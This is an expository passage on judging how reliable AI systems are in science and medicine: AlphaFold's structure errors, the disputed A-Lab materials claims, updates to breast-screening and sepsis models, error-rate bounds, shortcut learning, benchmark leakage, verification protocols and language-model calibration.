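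The details of AlphaFold's predictions are less reliable. In X-ray crystallography, researchers pass X-rays through a crystal of the protein and compute a map of where its electrons are, which shows where the atoms must be. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 of these maps. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions averaged 0.56, while the structures that experimenters had published averaged 0.86. The comparison was not entirely independent, because Terwilliger and colleagues had used AlphaFold predictions as a starting point for computing the maps. But any bias from this should have favored AlphaFold, so it can't explain its lower score.

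AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how well the distances to nearby atoms will match an experiment, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. Terwilliger and colleagues measured how far one marker atom in each amino acid was from its published position. They give the distances in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a meter. Neighboring carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart.

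| Confidence score | Median error | Share wrong by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *Two experiments on the same protein* | *0.3 Å* | *5%* |

The last row is there because proteins are flexible, and the same protein takes slightly different shapes in different crystals. Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions differ from experiments about twice as much as experiments differ from one another.

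The score is still very useful because errors grow steadily as it falls. Whether they matter depends on the purpose. A biologist who wants to know whether two proteins are distantly related can probably ignore an error of 1 Å, but a chemist who wants to fit a drug into a pocket on a protein's surface may not be able to.

Large errors occur at high confidence partly because the score concerns nearby atoms. Small errors can add up along a protein, so that each part is nearly right but distant parts are in the wrong position relative to each other. Distances between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart were typically wrong by 0.1 Å, and distances of around 50 Å by 0.7 Å.

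The proteins in this comparison were also easier than most. AlphaFold's score was above 90 for 86% of their amino acids, compared with 36% across all human proteins. Many of the low-scoring stretches probably have no fixed shape to predict. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* advises caution with proteins that have no detectable relatives among known structures, and with viral proteins, which often have few known relatives of any kind. Predictions are also weak for the effect of changing a single amino acid. Kovalevskiy and colleagues list two more weak points: antibodies bound to their targets, and proteins that switch between several shapes.

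AlphaFold was trained mostly on structures measured in crystals, so its predictions are also worth testing in other ways. NMR, for example, measures proteins in solution. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a comparison of 904 human proteins in which AlphaFold's structure was clearly better than the published NMR structures in 30% of cases and worse in 2%. In another study, researchers used chemicals to link amino acids that lay close to each other inside human cells. For proteins with no measured structure, 92% of these links were consistent with AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions.

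### Do the predictions count as knowledge?

Scientists often use a protein structure from AlphaFold's database of over 200 million without testing it. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* asks whether anyone then knows that the protein has that structure. A good record doesn't seem to be enough, since nobody would give a Nobel Prize to a guru who kept correctly predicting discoveries worthy of one. The paper argues that an untested prediction about a particular case counts as scientific knowledge only if it follows from something scientists already know, as the return of Halley's comet in 2061 follows from the theory of gravity.

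No human knows a general principle for how proteins fold. The paper nevertheless concludes that AlphaFold's predictions can be scientific knowledge, because AlphaFold may have learned such a principle, and science can know things that no scientist knows. It relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks that knowledge can belong to science as a social system. The system must have ways to filter out false claims, and the claims that survive must be usable in further research.

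AlphaFold probably has not learned a general principle for how a chain of amino acids determines its shape. A system that had should do better with proteins that have few known relatives and with changes to a single amino acid. AlphaFold's trouble with both suggests that it depends heavily on comparing related proteins.

The paper also gives Neptune as an example of a prediction that arguably counted as knowledge before anyone had seen the planet. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where Neptune must be, and astronomers found it there. But when he tried to explain Mercury's odd orbit in the same way, he predicted a planet that does not exist. Both predictions came from the best theory available, and astronomers needed telescopes to find out which was right.

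It may be more useful to ask how far to trust each kind of claim about a protein. If AlphaFold is confident about a domain with well-studied relatives, the overall fold it predicts is as reliable as much of what scientists call knowledge. The exact position of a single amino acid is less reliable, because one in ten high-confidence positions is wrong by more than 2 Å. Terwilliger and colleagues describe the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses", which seems right for details like these.

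### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

A test can use real measurements and still fail if the system's own assumptions shape how people read them. In November 2023 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Calculations had predicted that the target compounds would be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the pattern of peaks each product made when it scattered X-rays, which depends on how a crystal's atoms are arranged. Software used the peaks to classify each sample as mostly the intended material or not.

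Just over three months later, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that none of the materials was new. The most common problem was disorder. In an ordered crystal, two metals might alternate like the black and white squares of a chessboard, while in a disordered one they are scattered at random across the same positions. Many of the A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form.

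X-rays can sometimes distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one. One of the supposed discoveries contains magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen. If its metals were ordered as predicted, one peak in the X-ray pattern would be 59% as high as the tallest. In the disordered version, which chemists described in 1995, it would be 33% as high. The measured peak was far lower than the ordered version would produce. Five other supposed discoveries were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

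Leeman and colleagues checked 36 samples that the original paper had classed as full successes, including two that had needed human help. They saw no evidence of the predicted ordering in 24 of them, and in 18 the model fitted the measurements very badly. Some samples had both problems, and only one was free of all the faults they were looking for.

The A-Lab's check missed the disorder because it assumed, as the predictions did, that the materials were ordered. The Materials Project, a database that contains only ordered structures, had supplied both the targets and the expected X-ray patterns that the software used to identify them. Leeman and colleagues also object that the software looked for signs of the new material without properly ruling out known ones. They recommend first trying to explain the X-ray peaks with known compounds that the same ingredients could form.

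A made-up example shows how much a shared blind spot can matter. Suppose a system makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true and 40 false, and 30 of the false ones result from ignoring disorder. An independent check that catches 90% of false claims would miss 4, so about 6% of the claims it accepted would be false. A check that also ignores disorder might catch 9 of the other 10 false claims but none of those 30. It would then accept 31 false claims, about a third of all the claims it accepted.

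In 2026 *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. They said they had meant the materials were new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. They withdrew one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes out of 57 targets. They then reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. This confirmed 36 of the 40 and left the other four undecided.

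The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a target as made if the sample contains either an ordered or a partly disordered version, so the most common fault that Leeman and colleagues found no longer counts as a fault. The A-Lab can apparently make a compound that somebody asks for, which is a real achievement, but even after the correction, the evidence does not show that it discovered any compounds. The corrected paper still refers to "41 novel compounds" in one summary line.

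### Tests that come too late, or not at all

Good tests can be slow. The Swedish trial took almost five years from the first woman's screening to the final results, partly because the researchers had to wait two years to see which cancers turned up.

Other questions don't allow a trial at all. Engineers can't wait for a series of thousand-year floods to test an AI system that controls a dam's gates. They can test the gates and simulate a flood, but then they are relying on the simulation. And a trial that follows patients for two years can't show whether radiologists who have used the software for twenty years will still notice the cancers it misses.

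The software may also have changed by the time a trial ends. The Swedish researchers tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, over a year before the trial's final results came out.

Running another trial for every update would be impractical, but researchers can more easily test a new version on past screenings where they already know which women had cancer. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian screenings from 2009 to 2018. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at these screenings and missed another 200 that doctors diagnosed later. The table shows how many of these cancers got a score of 10, which in the Swedish trial meant that a second radiologist would read the mammogram.

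| Cancers | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 | Scores that rose to 10 | Scores that fell from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Diagnosed later (200) | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The new version looks better overall, but mainly on cancers that two radiologists had found without it. This could still be valuable, because only one of the two radiologists had been suspicious of 23 of the 58 cancers whose scores rose to 10, and a screening program with a single reader might have missed them. For the cancers that radiologists missed, the totals barely changed, but 47 of the 200 women would have gained or lost a second reader. Larsen and colleagues were surprised that an update lowered the scores of any cancers found at screening.

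AlphaFold's updates have been uneven too. Elofsson (2025) notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that AlphaFold3 outperformed AlphaFold2 on the easier proteins in the 2024 contest but not on the harder ones.

Rerunning old mammograms can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. The total number of screenings given a score of 10 also rose by 642 with version 2.1, and Larsen and colleagues don't know how many more false alarms that would cause. The images all came from one manufacturer's machines, so other clinics might get different results. A clinic considering an update could run it on its own past mammograms, have a radiologist look at every known cancer whose score fell, and keep counting interval cancers after the new version is in use.

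## Measuring how often the system is wrong, and where the figure stops applying

A clinic that keeps counting the cancers its software misses is building a track record for that software. For routine scans and weather forecasts, a track record is often the best available evidence of how far to trust a system. But the error rate can mislead if it isn't measured carefully.

### From a sample to a bound

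Measuring an error rate takes five steps:

1. Define the class of cases that the figure will cover.
2. Draw a random sample from that class.
3. Find the ground truth for each case in the sample.
4. Count the system's errors.
5. Work out how high the true error rate could be, given that count.

The choice of class can greatly change the result. Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, has a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. When they used only each stay's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, meaning that a patient who developed sepsis outscored one who did not 86% of the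 time. When they checked hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62. The first method gave six false alerts for every true one and the second gave 24, which is probably closer to what a nurse answering the alerts would experience.

The sample should be random because people who choose cases by hand tend to choose clear or memorable ones. The cases should also be independent. If 300 scans come from 60 patients, and the system gets either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the sample gives only as much information about the error rate as 60 independent scans.

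People can disagree about the ground truth. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of the sepsis model, they found it much less accurate than Epic had. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, this was partly because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Mistakes in the ground truth also limit how low an error rate anyone can measure. If the ground truth is wrong once in 100 cases, it can't show that a system is wrong only once in 10,000.

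A system that makes no errors in 300 cases may still have a true error rate above zero. A system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases would get through 300 without a mistake about 74% of the time. To set an upper limit, we can find the error rate at which a sample with no errors would be unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.99%, so the *95% upper bound* is just under 1%. The *rule of three* gives almost the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of cases, which here gives 3/300 = 1%.

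The bound means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would produce a sample with no errors at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

If the system makes three errors in 300 cases, the observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be lower or higher. Three or more errors would occur only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.2%, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 2.9%. The exact 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

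Many tests of AI systems use a simpler formula based on the central limit theorem (CLT). For three errors in 300, it gives an interval of −0.1% to 2.1%, although an error rate can't be negative. For zero errors, it gives 0% to 0%, which would mean the system is never wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 questions that these "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. For three errors in 300, the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 2.9%.

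Showing that errors are very rare takes a very large sample. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of at most one error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error. If a specialist needs five minutes per case, checking them all takes 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. If a single error turns up, the number of cases needed rises to about 47,000.

### What an average hides

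Suppose 5% of patients have a metal implant that shows up on their scans. A random sample of 300 scans will include about 15 from these patients. If the system makes no errors on the sample, its overall error rate is probably below 1%. But its error rate on implant scans could still be about 18%, because a system with that error rate would get all 15 right about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.18)¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). Those errors would add only 0.9 percentage points to the overall error rate.

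Tuttle and colleagues found a large difference of this kind between age groups. At the alert threshold they used, the sepsis model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall, but 67% among patients over 69 and 35% among those under 34. The youngest group had 54 cases, so its true figure could be from about 24% to 49%. At the same threshold, the model raised false alarms for a third of the older patients without sepsis and less than 1% of the younger ones. A hospital might therefore do better with a lower threshold for young patients.

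### When a system tries thousands of hypotheses

AI systems can try far more hypotheses than people can, which makes ordinary statistical evidence much weaker. Researchers often accept a finding if chance alone would produce a result that strong at most 5% of the time. If a system tests 10,000 false hypotheses by this standard, about 500 will pass. Suppose it also tests 100 true hypotheses and 80 of those pass. Then 500 of the 580 findings, or 86%, are false. Someone who sees only one of these findings, and is told it passed at the 5% level, has no way of knowing that most of them are false.

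The same thing happens when people choose among systems. If a company tests 100 models that each have a 1% error rate, about five of them will get through 300 cases without a mistake. The company could advertise one of those five as having a perfect score.

The best remedy is to test the winners again on data that nobody used in the search. Only about 25 of the 500 false findings would pass a second test at the 5% level. For this reason, machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts: one to train models, one to choose between settings, and one for a final test. If they then choose a different model because of the final result, they need new test data.

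Another remedy is to correct for the number of tries. Dividing 5% by 10,000 gives a threshold of 0.0005% for each hypothesis. The chance that at least one false hypothesis passes can't exceed the sum of each one's chance of passing, so it is at most 5%. But such a strict threshold also rejects true hypotheses with only moderately strong evidence. People also have to know how many hypotheses the system tried, including the ones it discarded.

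Some programs look for patterns without any hypothesis to test. Genevera Allen told Science News that a program asked to find three or four groups of patients will find that many. Allen recommends repeatedly making random changes to the data and checking whether the same groups keep appearing. This is a good way to catch groups that depend on a few odd patients. But every altered copy comes from the same original data, so a false group created by one clinic's faulty equipment will probably keep appearing too.

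### When the cases change

A correctly measured error rate can still mislead people who use the system in a different setting. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases people tested a system on and the cases they now use it on.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted by 2021. That year, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined studies totaling 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

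The second version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Each health system had first adjusted the new version to its own past patients, which may explain part of the improvement.

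Even so, no single figure describes the new version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

Some figures change with how common a condition is, even when the model works exactly as before. At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 patients in the study developed sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of them, along with 163 of the other 959, so 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis. If only 10 patients in 1,000 developed it, and the model were just as good at telling the two groups apart, it would flag 6 of them and about 168 others, so only about 3% of the flagged patients would have sepsis.

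Accuracy also depends on hospital procedures. Staff often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, so an early false alarm can silence a later alert that would have been right. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour mute, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

### Right answers from the wrong clues

A system may also do well on a test by using a clue that is useless elsewhere, which researchers call *shortcut learning*. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where only 1.2% did. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

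Much of the higher score probably came from telling the two hospitals apart. Another network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from over 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gave an AUC of 0.861, without any information about the patient's lungs. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, which made this clue useless, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

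They then built training sets that made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Networks trained on these sets did better than networks trained on balanced sets on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

Later studies found similar problems. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks for detecting COVID-19 were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources but poor on those from new ones. The networks could pick up on differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* lists surgical clips and writing on the image as other possible shortcuts.

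In *RoentMod* (2026), researchers digitally added signs of one disease to normal chest X-rays, and existing models then gave higher probabilities for other diseases as well. Some of these increases may be reasonable, since fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia. But the result suggests that a model may report a disease because of signs that belong to another.

A test score often can't show which clue a system relies on. *Underspecification* means that several different rules do equally well on the training data and the test. Suppose every pneumonia patient in a dataset was too ill to leave bed, so staff used a portable X-ray machine, while everyone else went to the main scanner. One network might learn to recognize cloudy lungs, and another to recognize images from portable machines. Both could get a perfect score on the test. In a clinic that only had portable machines, the second network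 would diagnose pneumonia in every patient.

It therefore helps to compare models case by case, as researchers did with the two versions of the breast-screening software Transpara. The versions flagged almost the same number of cancers that radiologists had missed, but often in different women.

### Leaked test questions

A test is much less useful if the system has already seen the questions. Language models train on text from the internet, which may include published tests and their answers. Suppose a model has memorized 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test and can answer 70% of the others. It will score 76%, although it would get only about 70% on new questions.

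Companies can also tailor a model to a test without having the exact questions. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) cites cases reported in 2025 in which model owners fitted their models to an evaluation's biased data, and the results did not carry over to other data. Leaks can also be accidental, as with the compound the A-Lab's researchers had to withdraw.

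The obvious solution is to test the model on questions that did not exist or had not been published when its developers finished it. The protein-folding contest CASP does this with newly measured structures, and LiveBench, a test for language models, frequently replaces its questions. But good new questions are expensive to write, so these tests are often small. Bowyer and colleagues found an average of 55 questions per task in LiveBench. A model that answered all 55 correctly could still have a true error rate of about 5%.

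### Drawing the boundary

If people know which types of case might have different error rates, they can test each type separately, which statisticians call *stratified* testing. If 5% of a hospital's scans are implant scans, a random sample would need about 6,000 scans to include 300 of them, but the hospital can look for those 300 in its records instead. It can still work out the overall error rate by weighting the rate for each type by that type's share of all scans. With errors on 1% of ordinary scans and 10% of implant scans, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

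Testing many types brings back the problem of many tries. If a hospital computes 95% bounds for 20 types of scan, up to one of them may be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, it needs a 99.75% bound for each. Getting such a bound down to 1% takes about 600 error-free scans of each type instead of 300.

Some systems also have a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which measures how much each case differs from the training data and refers unusual ones to a person. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans come from a new kind of scanner. A detector that flags 90% of these and 5% of the others will refer about 93 scans and miss 5 of the unfamiliar ones. But people can measure the 90% rate only on the kinds of unfamiliar scan they have thought of. The system can also get ordinary-looking cases wrong.

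A simple rule can sometimes do the same job. Epic recommends disregarding its model's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. This is sensible, but it meant that Wong and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, so the AUCs they report don't cover those patients.

After release, people can keep checking a random sample of the system's answers. Suppose a system had a 2% error rate in testing. A hospital using it checks 100 cases a month and investigates if it finds six or more errors. If the rate stays at 2%, the hospital will have a false alarm about once every five years. If the rate rises to 6%, the hospital has a 56% chance of noticing in the first month and a 91% chance within three. Checking more cases would reveal the problem sooner.

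Once doctors act on a system's answers, its error rate becomes harder to measure. If an alert leads them to treat an infection before it turns into sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm. Treatment can also make a wrong prediction look right, as when a pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because intensive care had improved their outcomes. To keep the system's predictions from affecting treatment, hospitals can run it for a while without showing them to anyone, as those in Tuttle and colleagues' study did.

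### Cases of a kind nobody has tested

None of these methods can guarantee that a system will be right about a kind of case that nobody has tested. A system may have read a million scans correctly and still fail on the first scan from a newly invented machine. We can expect it to succeed there only if we assume that the new scans resemble the old ones in every way that affects its answers, and we can't confirm that from its record alone.

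The usual reply is that theories and human experts also come with no guarantee about unfamiliar cases. Newton's law of gravitation had an excellent record before astronomers found that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from what the law predicted. A radiologist with thirty years' experience may misread the first case of a new disease. If we required such a guarantee, we could not rely on any theory or expert.

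This is a good answer to people who demand certainty only from AI. But people who rely on theories or experts often get some warning that an answer may be wrong. A physicist can see from Newton's equation which quantities matter, and a radiologist may notice that a scan looks strange even without knowing what is wrong. Different radiologists also make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model can all make the same one. According to Wong and colleagues, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model in August 2025. The model could make the same mistake at many of them, although adjusting it locally might prevent this at some.

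### Checking a seller's claim

The only available accuracy figure often comes from the company selling the system. In the slides for *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who wants $1,000,000 for a model with "80% accuracy". The buyer could test the model on cases with known answers, but labeling those cases may be expensive. Estimating an accuracy of around 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 labeled cases, and estimating it to within 1 point takes about 6,100.

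The buyer may also wonder whether 80% is any good. On a hard problem it might be the best anyone could do, while on an easy one a much cheaper model might get 95%. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, introduced *PAC verification* to answer this. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The seller acts as the prover and the buyer as the verifier, as in other interactive proofs. If L(h) is the error rate of the model h, the buyer wants to confirm that

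L(h) ≤ L(best) + ε

where L(best) is the lowest error rate that any model in a chosen class can achieve, and ε is a small margin. An honest seller with a good enough model will very probably convince the buyer, and a dishonest one will very probably fail to pass off a worse model.

How much less data it takes to verify a good model than to find one depends on the class of models. The flexibility of a class, d, is the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. The data needed to find a good model grows roughly in proportion to d. For some classes, the data needed to verify one grows only with the square root of d. But Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class for which verifying takes almost as much data as finding.

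*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient method for rules that depend on only a few of their inputs. If a diagnosis depends on three of a million yes-or-no measurements, and every combination of measurements is equally likely, the number of labeled examples the verifier needs does not grow with the total number of measurements. Real medical data rarely meet these conditions, and a large language model depends on far more than a few inputs.

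A buyer who only wants to check the 80% can use an *interactive proof of proximity*, which confirms that a claimed figure is close to the truth. In a simple version, the buyer collects 10,000 new X-rays and sends them to the seller. The seller pays radiologists to read them all, runs the model and commits to a complete list of results. The buyer then picks 300 at random and has an independent radiologist check them.

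If the seller has falsified 1% of the list, the chance that none of the false entries is among the 300 is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. This is the same calculation as for the rule of three. If all 300 entries are correct, the buyer can be fairly confident that the list overstates the model's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Chance variation in a sample of 10,000 adds about 0.8 points. So the buyer knows the accuracy to within 2 points after paying for 300 diagnoses. Without the seller's help, 300 diagnoses would have left a margin of about 4.5 points. (Each of the two steps can go wrong up to 5% of the time.)

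Couteau and colleagues show that, in general, the buyer's checks grow in proportion to 1/g and the seller's work in proportion to 1/g², where g is the gap between claims the buyer must accept and claims the buyer must reject. The buyer also has to collect about 1/g² new cases, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the seller can avoid this. The method therefore saves money when labeling a case costs much more than collecting it.

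Honest radiologists sometimes disagree, so a buyer who rejected the list after one mismatch would turn away honest sellers. Couteau and colleagues have a version that allows for disagreement, but it works only when the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. If the two sides' radiologists disagree on 2% of the X-rays, the buyer can't use this version to settle differences of 4 points or less.

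A buyer who tests the system on computer-generated cases does not have to collect real ones, but the result then applies only to generated cases. Suppose the two kinds of case are so similar that no system's overall error rate could differ between them by more than 1 percentage point. For a group that makes up 5% of the generated cases, Couteau and colleagues' formula still allows the error rate to differ by up to 50 points. Any certificate also covers only the model that the buyer tested, so the seller needs a new certificate after an update.

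A buyer choosing between two models can use their sellers to check each other. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) gives the example of models that make predictions about proteins, where finding the ground truth may take an expensive experiment. Both sellers report what they claim are the true results for the same proteins. If they disagree, the buyer runs an experiment on one disputed protein and accepts the whole list from whichever seller was right. This works if one seller has been honest throughout, but if both have lied about different proteins, the accepted list may still be false.

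Canetti and colleagues also have a more precise method for models whose error rates are very close. With a margin of 10%, if the better model is wrong about 1% of cases, the buyer will very probably get one that is wrong about no more than 1.1%, after checking the ground truth at most once. This guarantee assumes that all cases are equally likely. In a more general setting, the chosen model's error rate could be slightly over three times the better one's. The sellers may also have to do work that grows exponentially with the size of the inputs, which would be impossible for many real problems. And because the method compares the models only on cases where they disagree, it can pick the better model without showing whether either is good enough to buy.

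## How sure the system is of one particular answer

A track record alone gives every answer it covers the same chance of being wrong. But suppose a system reads 90 of 100 scans correctly and marks 20 as doubtful, and those 20 include eight of its ten mistakes. A doctor can then recheck the 20, which leaves only two mistakes among the other 80.

Many systems give each answer a percentage instead of a simple mark. The percentage helps only if people know what it means. It is not always the chance that the answer is right, as with AlphaFold's confidence score.

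### When 90% means 75%

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a weather forecaster, following the statistician Philip Dawid. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days with a 10% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on for every figure.

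Suppose a system gives 200 answers at 90% confidence and 150 of them are right. That is 75%, so the system is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because a calibrated system would get about 180 right and would almost never get as few as 150.

Now suppose it gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 66 right, so it is underconfident by 6 points on those. To combine the two gaps, we can weight each by its number of answers:

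(200 × 15 + 100 × 6) / 300 = 12 points

This is the *expected calibration error*. A cruder measure compares the average confidence, here 80%, with the overall accuracy, 72%. It gives a gap of only 8 points, because the underconfident answers partly cancel the overconfident ones.

Users can correct for a gap between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy once they have measured it. If the system is right 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, they can read its "90%" as 75%. Measuring the gap requires questions with known answers, and the correction can be wrong if the system is later given different kinds of questions.

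### Calibrated but useless

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help with a particular answer. Suppose one system gets 80 of 100 answers right and states 80% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Another system also gets 80 right, but states 95% confidence for 80 of its answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 are right. This system is also perfectly calibrated, and its user can tell which answers to doubt.

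The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, captures this difference. For each answer, let p be the stated probability that it is right, and let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average of (p − y)², so lower is better. The system that always states 80% scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The other scores 0.07.

Misstating confidence worsens the expected Brier score, where lower is better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25.

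*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the human tester, but several with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. Overconfidence can cause this. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets a Brier score of about 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time but always states 100% gets 0.30.

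One can also ignore the size of the probabilities and check only whether they rank the answers well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model then tried to prove or disprove the other 87. The AUC was 0.714, which means that if we pick one conjecture the model settled and one it didn't, there is about a 71% chance that it had given the settled one the higher probability.

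That would be useful to a mathematician deciding which problems to give the model first. But halving all the probabilities wouldn't change the AUC, so it can't show whether a stated probability of 80% is accurate.

### Reading the model's own probabilities

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, people with access to these probabilities can read off the ones for A, B, C and D.

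The first stage of training, called pretraining, tends to make them well calibrated. The model predicts the next token of existing text, and the training penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives 90% to predictions that come true 75% of the time. Its average penalty on a yes-or-no choice is

−(0.75 × ln 0.9 + 0.25 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.65

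If it gave them 75% instead, the penalty would fall to 0.56, so training pushes the probabilities towards the true frequencies. Reinforcement learning has no such effect when it rewards only right answers. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

Token probabilities are harder to use when the model answers in its own words. The model may split its probability among "1890", "in 1890" and "the year was 1890", so each looks unlikely even if the model gives almost no probability to any other year. If the model has written a page of argument ending "so the answer must be", the next token may have a probability near 100% whether or not the argument is sound.

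### Asking the model

You can ask a chatbot how sure it is of an answer. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported some early success with this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). But the confidence a chatbot states can be worthless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chatbots with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

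*I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make a model's language more overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* found that larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, though newer models were not always better. So a chatbot's stated confidence of 95% is a poor guide to its accuracy until somebody has tested that model on similar questions.

### Asking the same question again

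Another approach is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a co-author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because the co-author was born in the autumn.

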